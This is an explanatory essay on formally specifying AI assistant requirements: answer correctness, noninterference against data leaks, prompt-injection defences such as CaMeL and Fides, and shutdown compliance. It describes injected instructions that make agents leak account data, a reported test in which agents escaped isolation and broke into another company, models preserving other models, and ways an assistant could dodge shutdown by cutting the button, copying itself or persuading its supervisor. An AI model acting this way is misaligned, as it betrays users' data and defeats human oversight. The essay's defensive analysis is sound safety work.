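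Weng and colleagues excluded 83% of the gaps as not exploitable, for instance because a later check caught the bad value. Of the rest, they grouped those that mattered to an attack or failure into 60 mechanisms, and they triggered 38 of these mechanisms. Small code changes stopped all 38 original failures but left some risk in 15 cases. The expected contracts are reconstructions, so other analysts might have listed different constraints. The trigger tests used a single model, which was not necessarily each system's default.

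### Refusals and "I don't know"

The firm may prefer an honest "I don't know" to a guess. It could weaken the postcondition to

a = "I don't know" ∨ Correct(q, f, a).

An assistant that always says "I don't know" satisfies this, even under total correctness, because it does return an answer. The firm therefore has to specify when the assistant may decline:

(Enough(q, f) → Correct(q, f, a)) ∧ (¬Enough(q, f) → a = "I don't know").

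Enough means that the files contain the evidence needed to answer. A postcondition can express this because it is still a relation between inputs and outputs. For open-ended questions, though, Enough may be as hard to define as Correct.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) builds this distinction into a method for specifying companies' AI agents. Each contract has five parts: the context and required evidence, the permitted inputs, a set of acceptable outcomes, a procedure for grading a run, and limits on things like cost and time. The grading procedure combines code checks with a language model's judgments and can return "pass", "fail" or "indeterminate". An indeterminate result counts as a failure for rules about safety or about declining to answer.

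The method counts a refusal as appropriate when evidence is missing and as avoidable when the agent had the evidence it needed. Limiting avoidable refusals prevents an agent from passing its tests by sending every case to a person. The contract also distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that something is absent. In Song's example, a program must find a total of 600 kilowatts of capacity at two data centers. One has 400, and the other's record is missing. A program that uses a common coding shortcut treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. A program that follows the contract reports insufficient evidence and names the site whose record is missing. If the record exists and shows zero, both programs correctly report the shortage.

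In a second example, an agent approves product reviews. A change to its prompt raises its overall pass rate from 91.0% to 93.5%, but the agent now approves three reviews containing personal data. The method blocks the change because the personal-data rule must hold in every trial. These examples illustrate the method but do not show how well it works, because the first is a three-case test of an ordinary program with no language model and Song made up the numbers in the second.

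### Requirements that span several answers

If the assistant gives the March total as 450 and later as 460, although the invoices haven't changed, at least one answer is wrong. One can tell this without knowing which, so consistency is worth requiring even when no program can check correctness. For each question q and answer a, the firm can write

G(says(q, a) → (¬differs(q, a) W changed(q))).

Once the assistant has answered q with a, it must not give a different answer unless the relevant facts change first. This is a safety property, so a postcondition could also express it with a history variable that records earlier answers. The requirement that separate sessions agree is a hyperproperty, because it compares traces.

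A monitor for this formula has to recognize when two differently worded questions mean the same thing. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, a system that translates the messages in a conversation into atomic propositions and checks them against formulas with past operators. Errors in the translation can make the verdict wrong.

The firm may also want the assistant to retract answers that turn out to be wrong:

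G(found_wrong → F retract).

The requirement to answer correctly is a response property, so no postcondition can express it, even with history variables. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) handles such requirements by marking a contract as active from its trigger until the agent responds.

Models have often failed to retract their wrong answers. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested three small models on wrong answers that they could recognize as wrong when asked separately. The models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the questions.

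Retracting an answer too readily is also a mistake. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After the models chose the right candidate every time, the researchers withdrew that candidate's priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models switched correctly 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate had the highest score, they kept the right answer only 46.7% of the time, or 74.5% if they first wrote a short explanation.

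A rule that required an AI system to retract an answer whenever a source was withdrawn would apply even when the remaining evidence still supported the answer. The system should instead have to retract an answer when the remaining evidence no longer supports it, and checking this requires a way to judge correctness.

### Correct with a given probability

Because a language model samples its words at random, requiring every possible answer to be right is usually too strict. *A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) attaches a failure bound β to a Hoare triple. The triple then means that from every starting state where P holds, the probability that S finishes with Q false is at most β. If two steps have bounds β₁ and β₂, the sequence rule gives them a combined bound of β₁ + β₂, whether or not their failures are independent.

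This requirement is stronger than a high benchmark score because it must hold for every starting state. A model that scores 99.9% on 1,000 questions might always answer 999 of them correctly and always fail the other one, in which case β is 1 for that question.

Repeated trials help reveal such failures, but establishing a small β takes many trials. Song recommends running each test case three to five times and passing it only if every trial succeeds. A case that fails one time in ten would still pass five independent trials 59% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

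Temporal requirements can also include probabilities. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces CTL's "on all paths" and "on some path" with the operator P≥p[φ], which holds at a state if the runs from that state satisfy φ with probability at least p. PCTL formulas describe models with probabilistic steps, such as Markov decision processes. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) defines a Markov decision process as a set of states and actions with a probability distribution over the next states for each available action. When a user or another outside party chooses the actions, the probability bound must hold whatever they choose.

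Suppose every call returns its answer at the next step. The firm could then require either of these:

P≥0.95[G ¬wrong]

P≥1[G(call → P≥0.999[X ¬wrong])]

The first requires at least a 95% probability that a session contains no wrong answers. The second requires each call to have at least a 99.9% probability of being right, whatever has happened before it.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a similar requirement for agents, with parameters p, δ and k. With probability at least p, the agent must never break a strict rule during the session. Also with probability at least p, it must recover within k steps every time its compliance with the more flexible rules falls more than δ below full compliance.

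Checking PCTL formulas directly on a language model is difficult because the number of possible texts grows quickly with their length. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a program that considers only the most likely tokens at each step. Its results therefore apply to a restricted version of the model that can't produce the unlikely continuations.

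A limit on the error rate in a log, such as "at most one of the last 1,000 answers was wrong", is true or false of a single trace, unlike a limit on the probability of error. *SoK* notes that ordinary past-time LTL has no arithmetic for such rates, so one has to encode the count in a finite set of states or use a richer language.

### A thousand calls

If each call is right with probability p and errors are independent, n calls are all right with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per call, the probability for 1,000 calls is

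0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368,

or about 37%.

| Accuracy per call | 100 calls all right | 1,000 calls all right | Calls until the chance falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,932 |

To have a 95% chance of getting all 1,000 calls right, the assistant could make only about one error in 19,500 calls. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that a small improvement in high accuracy can greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% lets the model complete a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

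### When errors depend on each other

If errors aren't independent, an accuracy of 99.9% per call is compatible with very different outcomes for sessions of 1,000 calls. If every call is wrong in one session out of 1,000 and the other sessions have no errors, a session is entirely correct with probability 99.9%. If every session instead contains exactly one wrong answer, at a random position, no session is entirely correct. Both cases have the same accuracy per call and an average of one error per session.

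Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, prove the same point using a coin flip. If two steps both succeed only on heads, each succeeds half the time, and both succeed together half the time. If one succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, each still succeeds half the time, but they never succeed together. Multiplying the two steps' probabilities gives one quarter in both cases.

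The second PCTL formula avoids this problem because it bounds the error after every possible history. The probability that 1,000 calls are all right is the probability that the first is right, times the probability that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. Each factor is at least 0.999, so the product is at least 0.999^1000, or about 37%, even if the errors are dependent. An average accuracy of 99.9% doesn't guarantee any minimum probability that all 1,000 calls are right.

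In practice, agents' errors often cluster. Lin and colleagues tested two models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the per-step accuracies underestimated the chance of an error-free run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite results in which an older model's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that difference. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that independent errors are a useful baseline, but that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

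The formula pⁿ also assumes that no error can be repaired. This is right for the requirement "every answer is correct" but too strict for a task where the agent can repair its mistakes. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a healthy run has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. If runs never recover, about 10% avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. If those that go wrong have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do.

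Clustering of errors makes error-free sessions more common but double-checking less useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When the two agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Suppose the firm used a second copy of its model to check every answer, and each copy was wrong 0.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in a million answers. With a 90% overlap, both would be wrong about once in 1,050. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the overlap in the experiments, but choosing that model from a different vendor did not reduce it significantly further.

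## The requirement never to exfiltrate data

The firm's second requirement is that no information from its confidential files may reach anyone outside. If the proposition "leak" is true at every step where secret data leaves the firm, the obvious formula is

G ¬leak.

The requirement never to exfiltrate data is a safety property, because nothing that happens after a leak can undo it. Like temporal logic, a contract can express this requirement, with a precondition on each outgoing tool call that the call carries no secret data. In both languages, the hard part is deciding whether a call carries secret data.

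### Copies, paraphrases and choices

If the assistant pastes a line of the suppliers' file into a message, a program can easily detect the copy by comparing the two texts. A paraphrase is harder to detect because it may have no text in common with the file. For example, the file may contain "3.80" and the message "we pay a little under four dollars".

A message can also reveal a secret without describing it. Suppose the suppliers' file records what a rival supplier charges the firm for a ream of paper. The assistant asks its regular supplier to deliver on Tuesday if the rival charges less than 4 dollars, and on Friday otherwise. "Please deliver on Tuesday" contains no price, but a supplier who knew how the assistant chose the day would learn that the rival charges less than 4 dollars. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) makes a similar but more general point that unsafe agent behavior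 can come from what influenced an action as well as from its content.

### Noninterference

The standard definition of secrecy, noninterference, does not require interpreting messages. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced it for systems whose users have different security clearances. It requires that deleting every command from high-clearance users would not change anything low-clearance users observe. Applied to a secret file, it requires that changing the secret not change what outsiders observe.

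To test the assistant, one compares two runs that differ only in the secret:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's price in the file | $3.80 | $4.20 |
| User's request | Arrange a delivery | Arrange a delivery |
| Message to the supplier | "Please deliver on Tuesday" | "Please deliver on Friday" |

The messages differ, and only the price can have caused the difference, so the assistant violates noninterference. Neither run shows the violation by itself. Someone who saw only run 1 couldn't rule out that the assistant always asks for Tuesday.

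### Why no set of traces is enough

Suppose some set P of traces expressed this requirement, so that an assistant keeps the price secret exactly when all its traces lie in P. Consider three assistants, each with one trace for each price:

| Assistant | Message if the price is $3.80 | Message if the price is $4.20 | Reveals the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday | No |
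| Always Friday | Friday | Friday | No |
| Price-dependent | Tuesday | Friday | Yes |

The always-Tuesday and always-Friday assistants reveal nothing, so P must contain all four of their traces. Both traces of the price-dependent assistant are among those four, so that assistant also satisfies P even though it leaks. Therefore, no such P exists.

Every LTL formula describes a set of traces, so no LTL formula or list of formulas can express the requirement. Adding history variables to a contract doesn't help, because they record only the run in progress. The firm could prevent this leak by requiring the assistant always to ask for Tuesday, but that would also rule out the harmless assistant that always asks for Friday.

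### Hyperproperties and k-safety

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named requirements of this kind hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, each of which is the complete behavior of one acceptable system. A system satisfies a trace property if each of its traces belongs to the property, and it satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its traces is one of the sets in the hyperproperty (Kuske, Winter and Zimmermann, 2026, *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties*). In the example, the hyperproperty contains the always-Tuesday pair of traces and the always-Friday pair, but not the price-dependent pair.

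Besides secrecy, Clarkson and Schneider give a limit on the mean response time over all of a system's runs as an example of such a requirement. Whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

They extended the idea of safety as well. Let M be a finite set of finite traces, and write M ≤ T if every trace in M is the beginning of some trace in T. A hyperproperty H is k-safety if, for every system T outside H, there is an M with at most k traces such that

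M ≤ T and ∀T′: M ≤ T′ → T′ ∉ H.

For a k-safety requirement, k finite runs are enough to prove a violation, whatever else the system can do. Ordinary safety properties correspond to k = 1. When all the outsiders' input comes at the start, the requirement that runs with the same public input look the same is 2-safety, because any assistant that can produce both runs in the table violates it. Some requirements need a larger k. If the firm splits a password into five parts and forbids the assistant to reveal all five across its sessions, showing a violation may take five sessions.

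Removing some of a system's possible traces can also make it violate a hyperproperty, but never a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Without the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. All its remaining traces were possible before, so it still satisfies every trace property that it did originally, but it no longer keeps the secret. An engineer who makes a language model more predictable by cutting off its unlikely outputs removes traces in the same way. Removing traces can't break a k-safety requirement, because it can't create the k traces that would prove a violation.

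### HyperLTL

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended LTL so that one formula can refer to several traces. In their logic, HyperLTL, ∀π means "for every trace π of the system", ∃π means "for some trace π", and a proposition with the subscript π refers to that trace. Let in stand for everything outsiders supply or already know at a given step, and out for everything they observe. The formula

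∀π ∀π′: G(in_π = in_π′) → G(out_π = out_π′)

requires any two runs with the same public input to look the same from outside. The two runs in the table violate it at the step where the assistant sends its message. This version of noninterference has the name observational determinism.

When outsiders keep supplying input during a session, two finite logs can't violate this formula for certain, because the inputs might still differ later. A variant with W removes the problem:

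∀π ∀π′: (out_π = out_π′) W (in_π ≠ in_π′).

Here the outputs must stay the same until the inputs differ, so a pair of finite logs can prove a violation.

Strict secrecy would make some ordinary work impossible. If the regular supplier makes an offer, the firm's reply will reasonably depend on what the rival charges. Clarkson and colleagues handle such cases by comparing only runs that agree on the fact the system may reveal. In their example, a password checker may reveal whether a password is correct and nothing more. For the firm, the formula would be

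∀π ∀π′: (G(in_π = in_π′) ∧ G(accept_π ↔ accept_π′)) → G(out_π = out_π′).

Two runs may now look different to the supplier if the firm accepts the offer in one and declines it in the other. If the firm makes the same decision in both, the assistant must write the same reply, so the supplier learns nothing about the rival's price beyond what the decision reveals.

### Assistants that choose at random

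An assistant that tosses a coin to choose between Tuesday and Friday reveals nothing about the price, but it violates observational determinism because two runs with the same input can produce different messages. Language models normally sample their words at random, so almost every assistant would violate this requirement.

Generalized noninterference allows random choices:

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″: G(secret_π″ = secret_π ∧ in_π″ = in_π′ ∧ out_π″ = out_π′).

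For any two runs there must be a third that combines the secrets of one with everything outsiders see in the other. The coin-tossing assistant satisfies this, because both messages are possible at either price. The price-dependent assistant doesn't, because it has no run in which the price is $3.80 and the message says Friday.

*Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) illustrates the difference with conference management software. A reviewer may see the reviews and decisions for the articles assigned to them, but should learn nothing about other articles. If the editor always chooses the most favorable recommendation for an article, the system satisfies both the deterministic and the generalized versions of the requirement. If the editor picks any of that article's recommendations arbitrarily, the system satisfies only the generalized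 version. If the editor also draws on reviews of other articles, the system violates both.

However, generalized noninterference considers only which runs are possible. Suppose the assistant chooses Tuesday 99% of the time when the price is low and 1% of the time when it is high. Both messages are possible at both prices, so the assistant complies, but the supplier can still learn almost as much from one message as before. A bare language model can produce nearly any text from any input, so it would satisfy the requirement almost automatically. A useful definition for systems that sample their outputs has to compare probabilities, which HyperLTL can't do. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) lists probabilistic extensions among the later developments of HyperLTL.

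Adding ∃ also makes the requirement harder to check. A finite set of logs can't refute generalized noninterference, because the missing third run could still appear in a later log. With a complete finite model of the system, a program can decide whether the system satisfies any given HyperLTL formula, but Finkbeiner notes that each alternation between ∀ and ∃ adds another exponential to the complexity of the check.

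### Triples over two runs

Preconditions and postconditions extend to two runs in much the same way. Finkbeiner credits Benton with introducing relational Hoare logic in 2004. Its triples have the form

{P} S ~ S′ {Q},

where P relates the starting states of two programs and Q relates their final states. To state noninterference, let S′ be a copy of S with a prime added to every variable:

{in = in′} S ~ S′ {out = out′}.

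A technique called self-composition gets the same result from Hoare's original rules, by treating the program and its renamed copy as one program, S; S′. For the price-dependent assistant, S is

```
if price < 4 then day := Tuesday
             else day := Friday
```

and the triple to prove is {true} S; S′ {day = day′}. Working backwards from day = day′ gives the weakest precondition

price < 4 ↔ price′ < 4.

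This condition isn't true for every pair of prices, so the triple is false. The calculation also shows that the program reveals only whether the rival charges less than 4 dollars. If the firm were willing to release that fact and no other, it could use the condition as the precondition, and the triple would be true.

Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works for every k-safety hyperproperty. For each one, there is an ordinary safety property that k copies of the system, running side by side, satisfy exactly when the system satisfies the hyperproperty. The slides *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions TLA* accordingly argue that an existing temporal logic can handle hyperproperties through self-composition, without new quantifiers. The original languages lack a second run to refer to, and one can supply it by changing the system instead of the language.

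Comparing two runs of a language model can expose a leak, even though nobody can compare all pairs of runs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares pairs of runs for agents that read untrusted text. In one example, an agent reads an account number and an email and then writes a summary. When the email contains planted instructions, the agent makes an outside request that includes the account number, so runs with different account numbers produce different requests. A reference version that only carries out the intended plan shows outsiders nothing in either run, so the leak comes from the agent and not from the task.

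Tests that find no leak are much weaker evidence, especially if each task runs only once. *AgentCIScope* (2026) measured privacy leaks on 936 tasks across several models and agent frameworks. The share of tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs was roughly 4 to 19 percentage points higher than the share with a leak in the first run. The framework also affected leakage. Claude Opus 5, for instance, leaked less in Claude Code than in OpenClaw.

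### Timing and failure to finish

Suppose the assistant sends "Please deliver on Tuesday" if the rival charges less than 4 dollars, and otherwise keeps working forever without sending anything. The relational triple above is true of this assistant under partial correctness, because the triple only constrains pairs of runs that both finish. But the supplier can learn from the silence that the rival charges 4 dollars or more. This leak violates the HyperLTL formula, because one trace contains a message and the other never does.

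Whether a formula detects a leak through timing depends on what out includes. Clarkson and colleagues give the program

```
while h > 0 do h := h − 1
```

where h is secret. The program never changes a public variable, so it satisfies observational determinism, but the time it takes reveals h to anyone who can measure it. To forbid this, out must include the moment when the program finishes.

*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) distinguishes two versions of noninterference. The progress-sensitive version requires everything outsiders can observe in one run to have a match in the other. The progress-insensitive version lets one run stop producing output early, as long as the two runs agree until then. Many tools enforce only the insensitive version because the sensitive one severely restricts loops that might not end.

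Neither version suits Cecchetti's example, a phone app that maps nearby attractions and should reveal only the user's region to its server. The app may hang where the phone signal is poor. This reveals a little about the user's location, which may be acceptable, but code from an untrusted developer might hang deliberately to reveal more. Cecchetti's system lets a programmer accept leaks like the one from poor signal while forbidding those that untrusted code can control. An AI assistant raises the same difficulty with every request, because the number of tool calls it makes can depend on anything it has read.

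### Tracking labels in a single run

A program that checks messages as the assistant sends them can't see what the assistant would have written if the price had been different. It needs a requirement on single traces, and information-flow control supplies one by attaching labels to data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list who may read each piece of data. When data from several sources is combined, only people on all the lists may read the result. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both. Data may leave only if every recipient may read it:

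G(send → recipients ⊆ readers(message)).

The requirement never to exfiltrate data is a safety property, and the labels serve as history variables, so a precondition on the send tool can also express it. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, relies on the same rule.

The labels on a language model's output are necessarily crude, because its context mixes text from many sources and nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced a given sentence. The safe choice is to give everything the model writes the combined label of its whole context. In the assistant's nine-step trace, only the staff may read the suppliers' file, so after step 5 only the staff may read anything the assistant writes. The rule then blocks the message to the supplier at step 6 and, if it also covers web searches, the search at step 8.

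The rule therefore stops the price-dependent assistant, but it also stops the always-Tuesday assistant, whose message reveals nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this loss of useful work as an open problem, along with deciding which parts of a context to label separately. It suggests, as one remedy, replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much each output reveals about the secret.

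Label tracking can also miss leaks. Suppose the firm has two public order forms, one for Tuesday and one for Friday, and a secret price determines which one the assistant sends. A check on the form's own label passes because both forms are public. Costa and colleagues show that their method guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that if the sequence of actions is fixed and only the secrets change, the public results stay the same. The choice of actions may still depend on a secret, and their model does not cover timing. Label tracking is therefore stricter than noninterference in some cases and weaker in others.

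They considered enforcing full noninterference but judged it too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any action visible to outsiders once the agent has used a tool that might read secrets, much as the flag on the firm's send tool does.

### CaMeL and Fides

CaMeL (Google DeepMind, 2025) and Fides (Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) apply these ideas to agents. Both mainly address prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in an email, web page or file, so they track where data came from as well as who may read it.

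CaMeL divides the work between two language models. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the plan and records the sources and permitted readers of every value. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool checks these records and allows or denies the call. *SPA* (2026) points out that per-tool policies can express more than a simple comparison of labels, but that the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

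Fides keeps the usual loop, in which one model chooses each action after seeing earlier results. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, so the label of its context doesn't change. For example, the firm's assistant could take the supplier's address from the confidential file without seeing the prices. If the model needs to know something about the hidden data, it can ask a separate model whose answer is limited to, say, yes or no. The firm's policy can treat a one-bit answer more leniently than free text.

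Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o and no label checks, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against Fides. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. These counts leave out cases that the researchers reviewed and decided weren't real successes, including some where the agent did what the attacker wanted but the policy allowed it. So no attack got past the policy, but the policy may still allow actions it should forbid.

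The checks had a large cost. When there were no attacks, the agents completed these percentages of the tasks:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With checks on, Fides completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1. Some tasks were lost because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Both GPT-4o and o1 are now old, so a current model would probably do better. In these tests Fides hid only untrusted data in variables, not confidential data, so the results are weak evidence of how well hiding secrets would work.

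*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's injection attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues later tested CaMeL without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, the plan passed the checks but didn't do what the user wanted. CaMeL and the researchers' own system, which checks plans before they run, both blocked another 17.

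A better model can write better plans and handle variables more reliably, but it can't complete a task that the policy forbids. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Fides treats the file as untrusted and by design blocks the resulting payments, even when the instructions come from the user's landlord.

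## The requirement to defer to shutdown

The firm's third requirement is that the assistant obey the stop signal and do nothing beforehand to block it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can state the first part, although the obvious formulas are wrong. The second part is much harder to state.

### Formulas for obeying the signal

Let "press" be true when the supervisor presses the stop button, and "off" be true when the assistant isn't running. The simplest formula, F off, requires the assistant to be off at some point. This forbids an assistant from running forever even if nobody wants to stop it, and it permits one that switches off for an update, restarts and then ignores every press.

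G(press → F off) ties the shutdown to the press but allows any delay. If the supervisor presses the button on Monday, the assistant can keep working until Friday. Adding a deadline rules this out and, as with any bounded response, gives a safety property:

G(press → F≤k off).

With k = 2, the assistant's nine-step trace satisfies this formula, because the signal comes at step 7 and the assistant is off at step 9. The formula permits the web search at step 8, since it doesn't restrict what the assistant does before the deadline.

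A short deadline can be dangerous. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine an agent that is putting up a building when the signal arrives. If it lets go of the heavy machinery at once, it may injure people nearby, but if it first takes down everything it has built, parts of it must keep running for days. The firm can combine the deadline with the earlier rule that the assistant may only clean up between a press and switching off:

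G(press → ((cleanup W off) ∧ F≤k off)).

The firm still has to decide what counts as cleanup.

An assistant could also switch off on time and restart a moment later. G(off → G off) prevents that, but it forbids the supervisor to restart the assistant too. A better version is

G(off → (off W restart)),

where "restart" is true only when the supervisor starts the assistant again. Laws rarely deal with restarting. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none gave a complete account of when it may resume.

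### Copies and subagents

An assistant could start a copy of itself on another machine and then switch off. To cover this, the firm can replace "off" in the formulas with "all_off", which is true when nothing the assistant has started, directly or through other programs, is still running. LTL has no variables that range over programs, so the controlling program has to keep a register of everything the assistant starts. The register is complete only if the assistant has to go through the controlling program to start anything.

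*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids the list by making the requirement recursive. An agent must shut down on request, must not interfere with the shutdown switch, and may create only subagents that satisfy these same conditions, including the one about subagents.

Finding all the agents can be difficult. Perez describes a July 2026 test of OpenAI's models in which about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, though they were meant to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

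Agents that the assistant didn't create also fall outside all_off. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they had information that other models were present. So the firm also needs a rule against interfering with the shutdown of any other system.

### A signal during or between calls

An input-output contract for a single call can't express the shutdown requirement. If the signal has already arrived, a precondition with a history variable can block the next call. But suppose a call that sends 200 messages is already under way, and the signal arrives after the third. The precondition was true when the call began, so the call can send the other 197 messages, return an accurate count and still satisfy its contract.

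The firm could change the postcondition so that an interrupted call must return "stopped", but a call that sent all 200 messages and then returned "stopped" would still satisfy it. A postcondition that also referred to a record of when each message was sent would catch this, but it would set no deadline for the call to return, even under total correctness.

In the nine-step trace, the signal arrives after the message tool has returned and before the search begins, so no call's contract applies at that moment. If the search tool's contract mentions only queries and results, the search at step 8 satisfies it. Even a contract that blocked every later call wouldn't make the assistant switch off, because the assistant could stay on without calling any tool.

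The requirement therefore has to apply to the controlling program, which can divide long calls into short steps, check for the shutdown signal before each one and end the session at the deadline. The program can enforce this deadline without the language model's help, but it needs the model to meet a deadline for answers.

### A button nobody presses

An assistant that keeps the supervisor from pressing the button satisfies every formula for obeying a press, because the trigger never occurs.

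Part of the problem is the definition of "press". If it means that the signal reaches the controlling program, the assistant can comply by cutting the connection. If it means that the supervisor physically presses the button, a press on a disconnected button violates the formula. But the second definition doesn't help if the supervisor can't reach the button or the assistant has talked the supervisor out of pressing it.

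The firm could add G ¬tamper and list the actions that count as tampering. Soares and colleagues thought such lists were generally unsatisfactory for agents more capable than their designers. If an agent can achieve more by avoiding shutdown, penalties for known methods give it a reason to search for methods that the list omits. They wanted a design that gave the agent no reason to look for such methods.

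### An invariant for the switch

Another repair is to require `G works`, where `works` means that pressing the button at the current moment would turn the assistant off. An assistant that disables the button violates this requirement as soon as it does so, even if nobody ever presses the button.

Nayebi defines a predicate of this kind for a game between an assistant and a human. In each round the assistant can act, turn itself off, or propose an action a and wait for approval, written w(a). If it waits, the human replies ON or OFF. Let f(S, w(a), OFF) be the state that follows S when the human replies OFF, and let S_sd be the set of shutdown states. Then

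ButtonFunctional(S) = 1 if f(S, w(a), OFF) ∈ S_sd, and 0 otherwise.

Taken literally, Nayebi's definition of S_sd makes ButtonFunctional 1 even when the switch is broken, because S_sd includes every state that follows when the assistant waits and the human replies OFF. This is easy to fix by defining the shutdown states independently, for example as those in which all_off is true.

G works is also too strict, because a power failure could make it false through no fault of the assistant. The firm could instead forbid the assistant to break the switch and add a duty to repair it or report the fault:

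G(¬works → F≤k (works ∨ reported)).

Soares and colleagues wanted agents to repair broken safety measures, or at least to tell their programmers about them. Nayebi's design scores an assistant on five objectives in strict order of priority. The second penalizes any change in the probability that the shutdown switch works, so the assistant would be penalized even for repairing a broken switch.

An ordinary log doesn't show whether "works" is true, because that depends on what would have happened if someone had pressed the switch. The firm needs a model of the system or regular drills, and a successful drill shows only that the switch worked at that moment. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the shutdown conditions. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves exactly when some other program halts, so a program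 that could always predict such behavior would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Nayebi argues that a randomized program can efficiently check a limited number of steps, though any check based on samples can miss a rare violation.

### A strategy for the supervisor

The branching-time formula AG EF off requires only that off remain possible, not that the supervisor can bring it about. An assistant that has disconnected the button can satisfy the formula because it could still turn itself off.

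Alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, separates these cases by treating a system as a game. At each step every player chooses a move, and the moves together determine the next state. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F off means that the players in A have a strategy that leads to off whatever the other players do. The firm's requirement becomes

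AG ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩F off.

In a game with three states, a supervisor can press a button to shut down an assistant. While the button is connected, pressing it turns the assistant off no matter what the assistant does. If the supervisor doesn't press it, the assistant can work, disconnect the button or halt. Once the button is disconnected, pressing it has no effect, and the assistant can work or halt.

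| State | EF off | ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩F off |
|---|---|---|
| Working, button connected | True | True |
| Working, button disconnected | True | False |
| Off | True | True |

AG EF off is true in this game, but AG ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩F off is false because the assistant can reach the state in the second row. The second formula is false even if the assistant would never choose to disconnect the button. If the firm gives the assistant no tool that can affect the button, the formula becomes true whatever the language model writes.

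The human in Nayebi's game has no strategy that guarantees shutdown. The human can reply OFF only when the assistant waits for approval, so the human can't shut down an assistant that always acts without waiting. Nayebi guarantees that the assistant will wait by giving it objectives that rank waiting first.

A strategy can exist without the supervisor knowing it. If the assistant could move the stop control to one of two menus, some click would always work, but the supervisor might not know which. The firm can require a single strategy that works in all the situations the supervisor can't tell apart.

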